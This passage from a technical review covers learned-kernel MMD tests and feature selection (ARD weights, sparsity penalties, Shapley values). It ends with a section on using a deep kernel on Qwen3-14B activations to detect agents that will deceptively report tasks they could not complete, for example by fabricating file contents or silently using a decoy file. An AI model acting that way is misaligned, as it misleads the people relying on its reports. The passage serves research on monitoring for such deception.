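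The cut-off rises with the number of strong features. When $K$ features have equal shifts, another feature gets zero weight unless its shift exceeds $\sqrt{K/(K+2)}$ times theirs. For ten features, the cut-off is 91 per cent of their shift. If ten features shift by 0.5 and an eleventh by 0.45, the eleventh gets zero weight, although a test on that feature alone with 200 samples per condition would detect its shift more than 99 per cent of the time. A weight of zero may therefore mean only that other features differ slightly more.

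### Copies and correlated features

Neural networks often represent the same information in several features, and this can reverse the order of the weights. Suppose six exact copies replace the stronger of the two features with squared weights of 5/6 and 1/6. The kernel depends only on the sum of the copies' squared weights, so the best total for the six is still 5/6. If they share it equally, each copy has a squared weight of 5/36 (about 0.14) and ranks below the weaker feature (about 0.17), even though the copies differ more.

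How weight is split between identical features depends on where the optimiser starts, because the objective does not require an equal split. Jordan, Liu and Ruan (2021), in *On the Self-Penalization Phenomenon in Feature Selection*, point out that identical features which start with equal weights keep equal weights throughout optimisation, by symmetry. Starting every weight at 1, as is common, therefore splits the weight equally between duplicates, which makes a duplicated feature look unimportant.

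Correlation also has an opposite effect, which is to give weight to features that do not differ. Suppose that feature 1 shifts and that feature 2 has the same distribution in both conditions but a correlation of $c$ with feature 1. This is the suppressor variable that misleads linear classifiers. If $c$ is at most 0.71 in absolute value, the MMD is largest when feature 2 has a weight of zero. Above that, the best weights are

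$$w_1^2=\frac{1}{2(1-c^2)},\qquad w_2^2=w_1^2-1$$

A positive weight on feature 2 makes the kernel mainly compare points with similar values of that feature. Feature 1 varies less among those points, so its shift is easier to detect.

| Two features, small differences | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shifts | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Squared shifts 2 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
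| Feature 2 shifts less than 58 per cent as far | 1.00 | 0 |
| Squared shifts 2 to 1, six copies of feature 1 | 0.37 each | 0.41 |
| Only feature 1 shifts, correlation 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| Only feature 1 shifts, correlation 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.28 |

In the last row, a feature with no shift of its own gets a larger weight than a shifted feature would get alone. Strong correlations occur in language models, for example in the hallucination neurons of Gemma 3 4B. Whether a weight on an unshifted feature is an error depends on how the right set is defined, but the weight never shows that the feature itself differs.

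### What the power criterion changes

Researchers usually maximise $J$, which divides the squared MMD by $\sigma$. The division changes more than the constants. For small mean shifts, $J$ is proportional to the gap between the witness function's means in the two conditions, divided by the function's standard deviation. With one shifted feature, it comes to

$$J\approx\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt2}\left(\frac{1+4w^2+3w^4}{1+4w^2+4w^4}\right)^{3/4}$$

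The criterion $J$ rises slowly as the weight $w$ falls towards zero, with no peak at $w=1$, where it is only 8 per cent below its upper limit. Any long lengthscale gives almost the same $J$, so the criterion hardly determines the overall level of the weights.

*On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) proves a similar result for a faster, noisier estimate of the MMD. With a Gaussian kernel and many features, the test's power against a mean shift does not depend on the lengthscale once the lengthscale is at least on the order of the square root of the number of features. In practice, Mitsuzawa and colleagues report that fitted weights may lie between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ on one data set and between 0.1 and 100 on another, so a fixed cut-off for "large" weights does not work.

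ARD weights can also fail to show which features shifted most. When lengthscales are long, the witness function is close to a weighted sum of the features in which feature $d$ has the coefficient $w_d^2\delta_d$, where $w_d$ is its ARD weight and $\delta_d$ is its shift. The sum that best separates two Gaussian distributions with small shifts has the coefficients $\delta_d$. Since the witness function's coefficients already include the shifts, the criterion is highest when all shifted features have the same weight, however much each one shifted.

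On a finite sample, the same reasoning shows which features get weight. Let $t_d$ be the difference between feature $d$'s sample means divided by its standard error. With long lengthscales, and ignoring chance correlations between features, the fitted squared weights are proportional to

$$1-\frac{1}{t_d^2}$$

or zero if $t_d$ lies between −1 and 1. With 200 samples per condition, a feature whose sample means differ by a full standard deviation has a $t_d$ of 10, which gives 0.99. A chance difference of 0.2 has a $t_d$ of 2, which gives 0.75. After taking square roots, the chance feature has 87 per cent of the real one's weight. About a third of all features that do not differ have a $t_d$ outside the range from −1 to 1, and all of these get some weight.

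The two objectives err in opposite directions. Plain MMD concentrates the weight on the few strongest features, while the power criterion spreads it almost evenly over every feature that appears to differ. When the squared shifts of two features are in a ratio of 2 to 1, the best squared weights are in a ratio of 5 to 1 under plain MMD and 1 to 1 under the power criterion, so neither ratio measures how much the features differ.

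An experiment by Mitsuzawa and colleagues fits this account. They compared the two objectives on synthetic data in which 16 of the 20 features differed between the conditions. Maximising plain MMD selected far fewer than 16 features, while maximising the ratio recovered more of the 16 that differed. In their mean-shift setting, all 16 true shifts were 0.5, and with 200 samples per condition the apparent shifts would vary around that value with a standard error of 0.1. Under plain MMD, a feature among 16 others of similar strength loses its weight if its apparent shift is even 6 per cent smaller than theirs, so many real features would drop out by chance.

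### What a weight of zero guarantees

ARD does have one theoretical result strongly in its favour. It concerns redundant features, which have the same distribution in both conditions and are independent of the discriminating set $S$. Mitsuzawa and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the MMD then splits into two factors:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_k(P,Q)=\mathrm{MMD}^2_{k_S}(P_S,Q_S)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[k_U(X_U,X_U')\big]$$

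The first factor involves only the discriminating features. The second is the average similarity of two independent samples on the redundant features $U$. For the Gaussian kernel, this average equals 1 when the redundant features have zero weight, and it falls when a redundant feature that varies gets a positive weight. For one Gaussian feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, the average is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, so the feature would reduce the squared MMD by 42 per cent.

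By Proposition 3, any weights that maximise the population MMD are exactly zero on every redundant feature with non-zero variance, even without a sparsity penalty. The result holds for any kind of difference and any number of features, and does not assume small Gaussian shifts.

Jordan and colleagues prove a counterpart for finite samples, using a classification objective that they call metric learning. When both conditions have the same number of samples, minimising this objective is the same as maximising an MMD, up to a constant, and what they call the signal set is the same as the discriminating set. If every weight starts above zero, small gradient steps reduce the weights of all features outside that set to exactly zero in finite time and leave at least one feature inside it with a positive weight. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the sample size. The theorem assumes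 bounded data and features that vary, and it allows weak dependence between the signal set and the other features. It doesn't specify how many samples are enough.

Both results guarantee that a feature with a positive weight at the optimum belongs to the discriminating set, but not that a feature with zero weight is redundant. *A Self-Penalizing Objective Function for Scalable Interaction Detection* (2020) states this for a related objective, whose maximiser always keeps at least one relevant feature and no irrelevant ones, but may miss other relevant ones. The paper's remedy is to run the optimisation several times on modified objectives and combine the selections.

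For activations, the discriminating set may be the whole vector. A positive weight on any coordinate would then be consistent with the theorem, so even this protection would not exclude any coordinate.

The guarantee also weakens under the power criterion. If a redundant feature is on in exactly half of the samples in each condition, every sample has the same average similarity to the others on that feature. Changing the feature's weight then multiplies the squared MMD and $\sigma$ by the same factor, so the population value of $J$ does not change, and zero is no better than any other weight. In a finite sample, noise in the estimate of $\sigma$ pushes the weight down, but this effect shrinks as the sample grows.

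### Constant features

Proposition 3 excludes features with zero variance, and these cause the most visible failure of ARD. If a feature has the same value in every sample, the difference between any two points on that feature is zero, so its weight has no effect on the kernel, the MMD or $J$. The gradient with respect to that weight is therefore zero, and the optimiser leaves the weight at its initial value.

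Mitsuzawa and colleagues demonstrate this with 20 features, of which two shift by 0.5 and the other 18 are always zero. All weights start at 1. After fitting without a penalty, the 18 constant features still had weights of 1, higher than those of the two features that differed. Ranking the features by weight would therefore put the 18 irrelevant ones at the top. The power criterion may well make this worse, because it tends to lower the weights of shifted features while leaving those of constant features unchanged.

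Constant features are easy to find and remove before fitting, and a sparsity penalty also drives their weights to zero. Nearly constant features are harder to deal with. If a redundant feature has a variance of 0.001, lowering its weight from 1 to 0 raises the squared MMD by only 0.1 per cent. Optimisers stop when the objective barely changes, so such a feature may keep most of its starting weight. Sparse autoencoders produce many features of this kind, because a feature may be active in only one or two texts of a data set.

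An unpenalised fit can also fail when the features vary freely. Mitsuzawa and colleagues increased the number of features from 20 to 500 while keeping 200 samples per condition and letting a tenth of the features differ. At 500 features, the unpenalised fit found none of the 50 that differed, and its F score, which combines precision and recall, had fallen to zero.

### Units, starting points and local optima

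An ARD weight depends on the units of its feature. If a researcher records a feature in milliseconds instead of seconds, its values become a thousand times larger and its best weight a thousand times smaller. This changes the ranking even though the test stays the same. Neurons in the same layer can have very different ranges, so ranking them by raw weight partly ranks them by how little they vary.

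The usual remedy is to rescale each feature first. Cai recommends standardising the inputs, because a long lengthscale could otherwise reflect either irrelevance or a large scale. Mitsuzawa and colleagues instead divide each feature by the median distance between its values, then rank the features by a multiplier applied to the rescaled values. This multiplier and the inverse lengthscale can rank the same features differently, because each feature has its own median.

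The median distance between samples can't be used to scale a feature that is mostly zero. If a feature is active in fewer than 29 per cent of the samples, it is zero in both members of more than half of all pairs, so the median distance is zero and we can't divide by it. Mitsuzawa and colleagues first replaced such medians with the smallest positive median among the other features, but found that this made the optimisation unstable. In their example, a feature is 2 in one sample and 0 in the other five. With a replacement scale of 0.1, the squared difference between 2 and 0 becomes 400 after scaling, which makes the kernel practically zero from the start. Dividing by the mean squared distance instead gives 3, and they used a scale based on the mean in a traffic simulation with many empty readings. Most sparse-autoencoder features would have the same problem with the median.

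The starting point matters even when the scale is sensible, because the objective can have several local optima. For example, if the mean of feature 1 shifts by 0.1 and the variance of feature 2 rises by 20 per cent, the plain squared MMD is highest at weights of about 0.67 and 1.0. But it has another local maximum at weights of 1 and 0, where it is about a tenth lower.

The weights the optimiser reaches depend on where it starts. Suppose feature 1 has the best weight for the current weight of feature 2. If feature 2's weight then starts below about 0.3, it falls to zero, and if it starts higher, it rises towards 1. Near zero, the benefit of weighting feature 2 grows with the fourth power of its weight, while the reduction in feature 1's contribution grows with the square. A small weight on feature 2 therefore makes the objective worse, even though a large one would improve it. As a result,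 the same data can lead to feature 2 being ranked first or appearing not to matter.

In *Taming Nonconvexity in Kernel Feature Selection*, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2021) connect this kind of problem to the choice of kernel. Earlier theory described the global optimum, but gradient methods guarantee only a local one. Ruan et al. prove that, with kernels such as the Laplace kernel, gradient methods can recover main effects and certain interactions without reaching the global optimum. Gaussian kernels lack these guarantees. The Laplace kernel uses the absolute gap $|x_d-y_d|$, where the Gaussian uses its square. At very small weights, a Gaussian kernel responds only to differences in means, while a Laplace kernel responds to any difference in a feature's own distribution.

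With a Gaussian kernel, one can check the weights by fitting from several starting points. Cai advises comparing the objective's final value across these fits and treating a wide spread as a warning about the weights. A narrow spread doesn't guarantee that the weights are reliable, because exact copies of a feature and constant features can have quite different weights at the same value of the objective.

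## Do methods built to select features recover the right ones?

Fitted ARD weights have no natural cut-off, and features that don't differ can keep large weights. Selection methods address both problems by discarding features during fitting. On synthetic data they recover the right features considerably better than raw weights do, but those experiments mostly use a few dozen features that are nearly all independent.

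### A penalty on the weights

Mitsuzawa and colleagues add a penalty to the power criterion. They first rescale every feature, then choose the weights $a_d$ that minimise

$$-\log \hat J(a_1,\dots,a_D)+\lambda\sum_{d=1}^{D}|a_d|$$

Here $\hat J$ is the estimated power ratio and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each weight now has to improve the ratio enough to offset the penalty it adds, so the penalty removes constant features.

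This penalty, known as the lasso in linear regression, works differently here. The kernel depends on $a_d^2$, so raising a weight slightly above zero improves the criterion in proportion to the square of the weight, while the penalty grows in proportion to the weight. As long as other features have positive weights, zero is therefore a local optimum for every feature's weight, however much the feature differs between the conditions. A weight that reaches zero during the fit tends to stay there.

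The penalty also favours keeping one of several near-identical features and dropping the others. For two identical features, weights of 0.71 and 0.71 give the same kernel as 1 and 0, but their penalty is 41 per cent higher. Which one the fit keeps can depend on noise.

Small positive weights remain after fitting, and no fixed cut-off works for all data sets, so Mitsuzawa and colleagues sort the weights into a histogram with 100 bins, find the lowest empty bin and select every feature above it. In their illustration, the weights are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.1, and they select only the fifth feature because it lies above the gap after 0.03. But if the 100 bins run from the smallest weight to the largest, the first empty bin is just above 0.01, and the rule selects four of the five features. With 20 features, at least 80 bins are empty, so the rule selects nearly every feature unless the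 unwanted weights are very close together. With 4,000 features, the weights may fill all the lower bins, in which case the rule selects only outliers.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best $\lambda$ depends on the problem. In synthetic tests, precision (the share of selected features that really differ) was highest at a $\lambda$ of about 0.03 when the variances shrank, and at 1 for every other kind of difference. A researcher with real data can't compute precision, so Mitsuzawa and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from the data. They raise it from 0.01 until only one feature is left or the selection stops changing, and take six evenly spaced values from that range as candidates. Their first method then works as follows:

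1. It splits the data into a training part and a validation part.
2. For each candidate $\lambda$, it fits the weights on the training part and selects features with the histogram rule.
3. It computes $\hat J$ on the validation part with the fitted weights.
4. It runs a permutation test on the validation part, using only the selected features. The statistic is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the samples along many random directions and takes less time than refitting the kernel.
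5. Among the candidates with a p-value below 0.05, it keeps the one with the highest $\hat J$. If there are none, it keeps the one with the lowest p-value.

A high $\hat J$ suggests that the selection includes most of the features that differ, and a low p-value suggests that it doesn't include too many others, because irrelevant features add noise to the test. The p-value check is weak when there are few features in total. If two of 20 features shift by 0.5 standard deviations and the validation part has 100 samples per condition, a test that compares the means of all 20 features at once would give a p-value below 0.05 nearly 90 per cent of the time. A selection of every feature would therefore usually pass.

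The method also returns features when the conditions don't differ, because step 5 always keeps one candidate. A researcher still needs fresh data for the final test, because the validation data was used in choosing $\lambda$.

The second method combines all the candidates instead of choosing one. It repeats steps 1 to 4 for ten random splits, each into equal halves, which takes 60 fits. It divides the weights from each fit by the largest of them, so that every fit counts on the same scale, and gives feature $d$ the score

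$$\hat\Pi_d=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathbf 1[p_{\lambda,i}<0.05]\;\hat J_{\lambda,i}\;\frac{a_{\lambda,i,d}}{\max_e a_{\lambda,i,e}}$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so fits with a high p-value don't count. Mitsuzawa and colleagues illustrate the score with five features, one split and three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Weights relative to the largest | $\hat J$ | p-value |
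|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | 12.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 1.0, 0.02, 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.2, 0.1, 1.0, 0, 0 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

The method excludes the first row despite its high $\hat J$. The first feature scores 7.4 × 0.5 + 3.1 × 0.2 ≈ 4.3 before averaging. The other four score 3.3, 10.5, 0.15 and 0.07, so the method selects the first three features.

Aggregation makes the selection more stable but does not independently confirm it. The ten splits reuse the same samples, so a difference that arose by chance in the full data set will show up in most of them.

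### The synthetic tests

In the main benchmark, each condition has 200 samples of 20 features. In the first condition, all 20 are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. In the second, two of them differ in one of the ways below. (In the last row, the other 18 features are constant in both conditions.)

| Kind of difference | The two features in the second condition | Difference in one feature, in standard errors |
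|---|---|---|
| Shifted means | Mean of 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Wider variances | Variance of 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Narrower variances | Variance of 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Heavier tails | Laplace distribution, same mean and variance | 1.4 |
| Correlation only | Always equal to each other | 0 |
| Shifted means, other features constant | Mean of 0.5 | 5.0 |

The last column is a calculation from the set-up, not a published result. It shows how clearly the difference would appear in a simple comparison of one feature's means, log variances or, for the heavier tails, average absolute values.

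Mitsuzawa and colleagues ran every setting ten times and scored the selections by precision, recall (the share of the differing features selected) and F score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Selecting all 20 features would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F score of 0.18.

They compared their methods with unpenalised ARD, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and the post-selection method of Lim and colleagues. All three had low F scores in the first four settings. Unpenalised ARD and logistic regression usually found the two correct features but also selected many others, so they had high recall but low precision. In the correlation setting, the method of Lim and colleagues had zero precision and recall, even though it was given the true number of features, because it examines each feature separately. The recall of unpenalised ARD dropped sharply when the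 other features were constant.

Both penalised methods had higher F scores than the three alternatives in most settings, and aggregation did about as well as choosing a single $\lambda$, or better. In some settings, aggregation beat a version whose $\lambda$ Mitsuzawa and colleagues tuned using the true answer. The advantage grew with more data. For the heavier tails, aggregation reached an F score of 0.87 with 600 samples, while the method with a single $\lambda$ needed 1,200 to do about as well. The alternatives did not improve with sample size, which suggests that noise was not their main problem.

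The comparison makes the new methods look somewhat better than they are. A plain test of each feature's mean, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 features, would detect each shifted feature 98 per cent of the time and produce one or more false positives at most 5 per cent of the time. The equivalent test of variances would detect 97 per cent of the smaller variances but only 44 per cent of the larger ones. Low scores on shifted means are therefore surprising. The histogram rule may be part of the cause, because unpenalised ARD and logistic regression used it too. Mitsuzawa and colleagues also chose the formula for the aggregate score after comparing ten candidates on the same six kinds of difference.

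In another version of the benchmark, 16 of the 20 features differed. Every method did reasonably well, but selecting all 20 features would already score 0.89. In the test with up to 500 features, where unpenalised ARD ended with a score of zero, aggregation declined more slowly than the other MMD methods. At 500 features it did about as well as the version tuned with the true answer, though the features were still all independent of one another.

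A faster estimate of the MMD made selection much worse. Its computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of samples, but it is noisier, and in several cases the fit found none of the right features. The faster estimate is therefore a bad choice when samples are scarce.

### A fixed number of features

Wang, Dey and Xie (2023), in *Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, limit the number of features directly. The researcher chooses a number $s$, and the method finds the weights $z$ that solve

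$$\max_z\;\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_z-\lambda\,\hat\sigma^2_z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{d=1}^{D}z_d^2=1\ \text{ and at most } s \text{ non-zero } z_d$$

The objective subtracts the variance instead of dividing by the standard deviation because a ratio is harder to optimise under these constraints. The lasso penalty encourages the fit to shrink all the weights together, and fixing the sum of their squares prevents this.

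Wang, Dey and Xie study three kernels. The table gives the number of training samples that their theory requires, ignoring constants.

| Kernel | Differences it can use | Training samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: a weighted sum of one-feature kernels | Each feature's own distribution | $s^2\log(D/s)$ |
| Quadratic: the square of such a sum | Also how pairs of features vary together | $s^4\log(D/s)$ |
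| Gaussian: an ARD kernel | Any difference within $s$ features | $s\log(D/s)$ |

With the linear kernel and no variance term, the solution is the $s$ features whose individual MMDs are largest in absolute value. The variance term makes the problem much harder because the features must be judged together, and there are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 features out of 100. Wang, Dey and Xie give an exact algorithm for the linear kernel and several approximations. With 1,000 samples, 100 features and $s=10$, the fastest approximation took about 0.07 seconds and a more accurate one took 0.9 to 2.1 seconds.

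For the quadratic and Gaussian kernels, they use a heuristic that repeatedly solves a simplified problem and sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. This heuristic is not guaranteed to find the best subset. The Gaussian kernel needs the fewest samples in theory but is the hardest to optimise.

The required sample size grows slowly with the total number of features. With $s=20$, going from 100 features to 4,000 multiplies it by only 3.3, which seems encouraging for detecting differences in activations. The theorem shows that, with enough training data, a test with the fitted weights will have high power on new data. It doesn't show that the selected features are the right ones, because one real feature among the 20 could be enough to give the test high power. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the best solution.

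In their lasso approach for the linear kernel, Wang, Dey and Xie replace the limit on the number of features with a limit of $\sqrt s$ on the sum of the absolute weights. They prove that this raises the best attainable value of the objective by less than a factor of four. This bound is useful for optimisation, but two solutions with similar objective values may still contain different features.

Their main simulations use 100 features, 20 of which differ, and set $s$ to the correct number. Selecting features gave more power than an MMD test on all 100. Sparse logistic regression had almost no power in three of the four settings, where the means were equal, because this kind of linear classifier can only use differences in means.

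In the mean-shift setting, a method's score depends on how a correct feature is defined. Feature $j$ shifts by $1/j$ for the first 20 features, and neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5. The benchmark uses the marginal definition, which counts only those 20 as correct. But the features form a chain of correlations, so the discriminating set contains all 100, and the conditional definition includes feature 21 as a suppressor. A method would therefore lose points for selecting feature 21, even though two of the four definitions count it as correct.

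The weakest of the 20 features would be hard to find by any method. Feature 20 shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, and an ordinary test of that feature alone would need about 6,300 samples per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift. With fewer samples, a method that selects 20 features will tend to include some that don't shift.

### Locations in place of features

Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, look for points instead of features. They fit a small number of test locations $v_1,\dots,v_J$, which are points in the feature space where the samples differ clearly. For each pair of samples $x_i$ and $y_i$, the test computes the vector

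$$h_i=\big(k(x_i,v_1)-k(y_i,v_1),\;\dots,\;k(x_i,v_J)-k(y_i,v_J)\big)$$

The average $\bar h$ of these vectors estimates the witness function at the $J$ locations. The test statistic is $n\,\bar h^\top C^{-1}\bar h$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $h_i$. Fitting the locations on one part of the data and testing on the other avoids selection bias. The computation time grows in proportion to $n$, whereas the usual MMD estimate compares all pairs of points.

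A location has a value for every feature, including those that don't differ, but it can sometimes reveal the feature that does. Suppose the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the lengthscale is 1, and a single location lies where the witness function is furthest from zero. If the mean of feature 1 shifts slightly, the location is 1.41 away from the average in feature 1 and at the average in all others, so feature 1 stands out. If the variance of feature 1 changes instead, the location is at the average in every feature, so it doesn't reveal which one changed.

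For language models, a location could still point to answers worth reading, as the witness function does.

### Dividing the MMD among the features

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, leave the kernel as it is and divide the MMD among the features. They use Shapley values, which come from game theory and share out a joint payoff according to each player's average contribution. The Shapley value of feature $q$ is

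$$\phi_q=\sum_{S\not\ni q}\frac{|S|!\,(D-|S|-1)!}{D!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{q\})-v(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all sets of features $S$ that leave out $q$, and $v(S)$ is the estimated squared MMD using only the features in $S$. The values of all features add up to the full squared MMD.

Computing $v(S)$ requires a rule for removing a feature. A Gaussian ARD kernel is a product of one factor per feature, $k=\prod_d k_d$, and the rule replaces the removed feature's factor with 1, which is the same as setting its weight to zero. This requires no retraining and no assumptions about the distribution of the missing feature.

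Adding feature $q$ to a set $S$ changes the similarity of two points $x$ and $y$ by

$$k_{S\cup\{q\}}(x,y)-k_S(x,y)=\big(k_q(x_q,y_q)-1\big)\,k_S(x,y)$$

If the fitted ARD weight $w_q$ is zero, then $k_q=\exp(-w_q^2(x_q-y_q)^2/2)=1$ for every pair of points. Adding feature $q$ to any set $S$ therefore changes nothing, so its Shapley value $\phi_q$ is zero whatever the data look like. Shapley values explain the fitted kernel, so they cannot recover a feature that the fit discarded.

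The earlier example with two features makes this concrete. The samples were (0, 0) and (1, 5) in one condition and (2, 0) and (3, 5) in the other. The estimated squared MMD is −0.14 with a weight of 1 on both features, 0.77 with the first feature alone and −1.00 with the second alone. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.77)+\tfrac12(-0.14+1.00)=0.82,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(-1.00)+\tfrac12(-0.14-0.77)=-0.95$$

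up to rounding, so they correctly credit the first feature even though the raw weights are equal. But if the fit had given the first feature a weight of zero, its Shapley value would be zero too, and a researcher would have no sign that anything was missing.

Shapley values fix some faults of raw weights. A constant feature gets a value of zero whatever its weight, because its factor in the kernel is always 1. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect its value if its weight changes to match. However, Shapley values still depend on how weight is split between identical features. Two copies with weights of 0.71 each share the credit equally, while weights of 1 and 0 give all of it to the first, even though the kernel is the same.

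A redundant feature that varies and has a positive weight lowers the population MMD, so its Shapley value is negative whenever the remaining features separate the conditions. But a feature with a negative value isn't always redundant. Suppose two independent features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, and both shift slightly between the conditions. The one that shifts less gets a negative value if its shift is less than 52 per cent of the other's.

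### Cost and tests of the Shapley method

Computing Shapley values by trying every set of features is impossible with 4,000 features, which have $2^{4000}$ subsets. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid this by using the kernel's product form. The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all sets of the same size, so for each pair of points the method requires only the sum of $k_S$ over all sets of each size. These sums are the coefficients of the polynomial $\prod_d(1+k_d\,t)$. The algorithm multiplies the factors from the first feature forwards and from the last feature backwards, then combines the partial products to leave out each feature in turn.

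The work for each pair of points grows with the square of the number of features. For 4,000 features and 200 samples per condition, the total is roughly $10^{12}$ steps, which is feasible. But the intermediate sums can reach about $10^{299}$ with only 1,000 features, the most that Mohammadi and colleagues tried. Double-precision numbers overflow at about $10^{308}$, so a hidden state with 4,000 coordinates would require rescaling these sums.

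In the main MMD experiment, ten of 20 features had the same normal distribution in both conditions. The other ten were normal in one condition and followed a Student's t-distribution with the same mean in the other. Shapley values separated the two groups correctly, with negative values for the ten features that didn't differ and positive values for the ten that did. In a control experiment with no difference between conditions, repeated 1,000 times, the Shapley values of all 20 features had nearly the same distribution.

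These experiments used a single lengthscale set by the median heuristic, so they don't show how well the method works on fitted ARD weights. The fixed lengthscale didn't discard any features before the Shapley calculation, which may be an advantage over a learned kernel for localisation, although a fixed kernel has less power when there are thousands of features.

The method doesn't apply to deep kernels, which don't split into one factor per feature. A researcher can instead compute the gradient of the witness function, which measures how much a slight change in one feature would change the function's value at a data point. Gradients are also incomplete explanations. At a peak of the witness function, the gradient is zero for every feature, even though the peak marks the kind of data most typical of one condition. And if the network has learned to ignore a feature, it contributes nothing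 to that feature's gradient.

### Results on real data

Mohammadi and colleagues compared nine measurements between men and women in a diabetes data set with 442 patients. Two blood measurements had the largest Shapley values, while body mass index and another blood measurement had values near zero. Plots of each measurement's distribution were consistent with these results. But the true set of differing features is unknown, and the plots can only check for differences in each measurement taken alone (the marginal definition).

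Mitsuzawa and colleagues compared photographs of cats and dogs, which is the application closest in size to a hidden state. They used 1,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, giving 4,096 features. Aggregation selected pixels around the eyes, from the nose to the chin, and on the forehead. The two pixels with the highest scores, one near an eye and one beside the nose, were more often dark in dogs. The selection is sensible, but almost any group of pixels on the face would have been easy to explain afterwards. Neighbouring pixels are also so similar that the method could have chosen others nearby.

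In two other applications, the researchers knew the cause of the difference but had no list of the features that should differ. One used pressure readings from a water network with a known leaking pipe. Pressure at the selected sensor changed visibly from the week before the change point to the week after. The other used a traffic simulation in which they blocked two lanes. Each simulated hour gave 768 features, from 64 sensors that counted vehicles in 12 five-minute intervals. Blocking a lane diverts traffic to other roads, so vehicle counts far from the blockage can also differ, and selecting those sensors wouldn't necessarily be an error.

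### From 20 independent features to thousands of correlated ones

The synthetic benchmarks have far fewer features than activations do, so fewer can look different by chance. With 100 training samples per condition, the largest chance difference among 18 features that don't shift is typically 0.29 standard deviations, well below the benchmark's real shifts of 0.5. Among about 4,000 features, chance differences can be as large as the real shifts, and no penalty can separate the two using the training data alone.

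More samples would solve that problem, but correlation is harder to handle. Suppose feature 1 shifts by 0.5, and feature 2 is a noisy copy that has a correlation of 0.95 with it and so shifts by 0.475. With 100 samples per condition, the copy will show the larger difference about 29 per cent of the time. If the right feature is the one that still carries information about the condition once the other is known, then feature 1 is right, and a penalised fit that keeps only one of the two will often keep the copy. The test on held-out data will hardly reveal the mistake, because both features separate the conditions almost equally well.

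With thousands of such features, the selected set may change between samples while its power stays the same. The benchmark with 500 features doesn't test for this, because it contains no near-copies. Its results support using sparse ARD to discard independent noise, but not to choose between correlated activations.

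## What do learned kernels find between honest and deceptive agent runs?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues applied a deep kernel to the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, while the model worked as an agent on tasks it could not complete. Before the outcome was visible, the kernel separated runs that would end in an honest report from runs that would end in a deceptive one. It detected this difference in real activations, which had thousands of correlated coordinates. The study does not rank features, and it leaves open several other explanations for the difference.

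### Tasks that cannot be completed

The five task types come from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In each, something in the environment blocks the task, and nobody asks or encourages the agent to lie.

| Task type | Obstacle | Honest outcome | Deceptive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tool | The file-reading tool fails | Reports that it could not open the file | Answers as if it had read the file |
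| Irrelevant file | The file lacks the information needed | Says that the information is missing | Gives a specific answer as if from the file |
| Local decoy | The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is next to it | Reports that it could not read the right file | Uses the decoy without saying so |
| Missing download tool | The agent must download a document and then use it, but has no tool for this | Reports the failed download | Continues as if it had the document |
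| Nonexistent file | The document to download does not exist | Reports that there is no such file | Invents the contents, sometimes in a fake file |

Deception of this kind is common. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models with the broken tool. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of failing to report the problem, at 27.5 per cent of runs, while Kimi K2 failed to report it in 97.5 per cent. A language model judged each run by comparing the agent's final response with what the task allowed. Invented content counted as honest if the agent made clear that it was invented.

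The original benchmark has only 200 tasks, so Li and colleagues generated more with GPT-5.6 and reviewed them by hand. They trained on 1,500 runs and tested on 500, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs in each set.

### From a run to a score

Every run has a decisive step, the first at which the agent's behaviour reveals the outcome, for instance by reporting the failure or fabricating a file. The detector uses only the steps before the decisive one. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 5,120 coordinates each, so stacking the layer averages turns each run into 204,800 numbers. The deep kernel's network reduces these to 300.

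Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2}{\sqrt{\hat V+\lambda}}+\lambda_{\text{type}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{type}}+\mathcal R$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the squared MMD. The first term is the usual power criterion with its sign reversed. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{type}}$ discourages the kernel from using differences between task types among runs with the same label, and $\mathcal R$ contains other regularisation.

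A two-sample test compares two groups, but a monitor has to judge a single run. Li and colleagues therefore keep the honest training runs $H$ and the deceptive ones $D$ as reference sets, and score a new run $G$ by how much further it lies from $H$ than from $D$:

$$s(G)=\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(\{G\},H)-\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(\{G\},D)$$

These estimates include each point's similarity to itself, because a set with one member has no other pairs. When we expand them, the term for $G$ with itself cancels, which leaves

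$$s(G)=2\left[\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}k(G,d)-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}k(G,h)\right]+c$$

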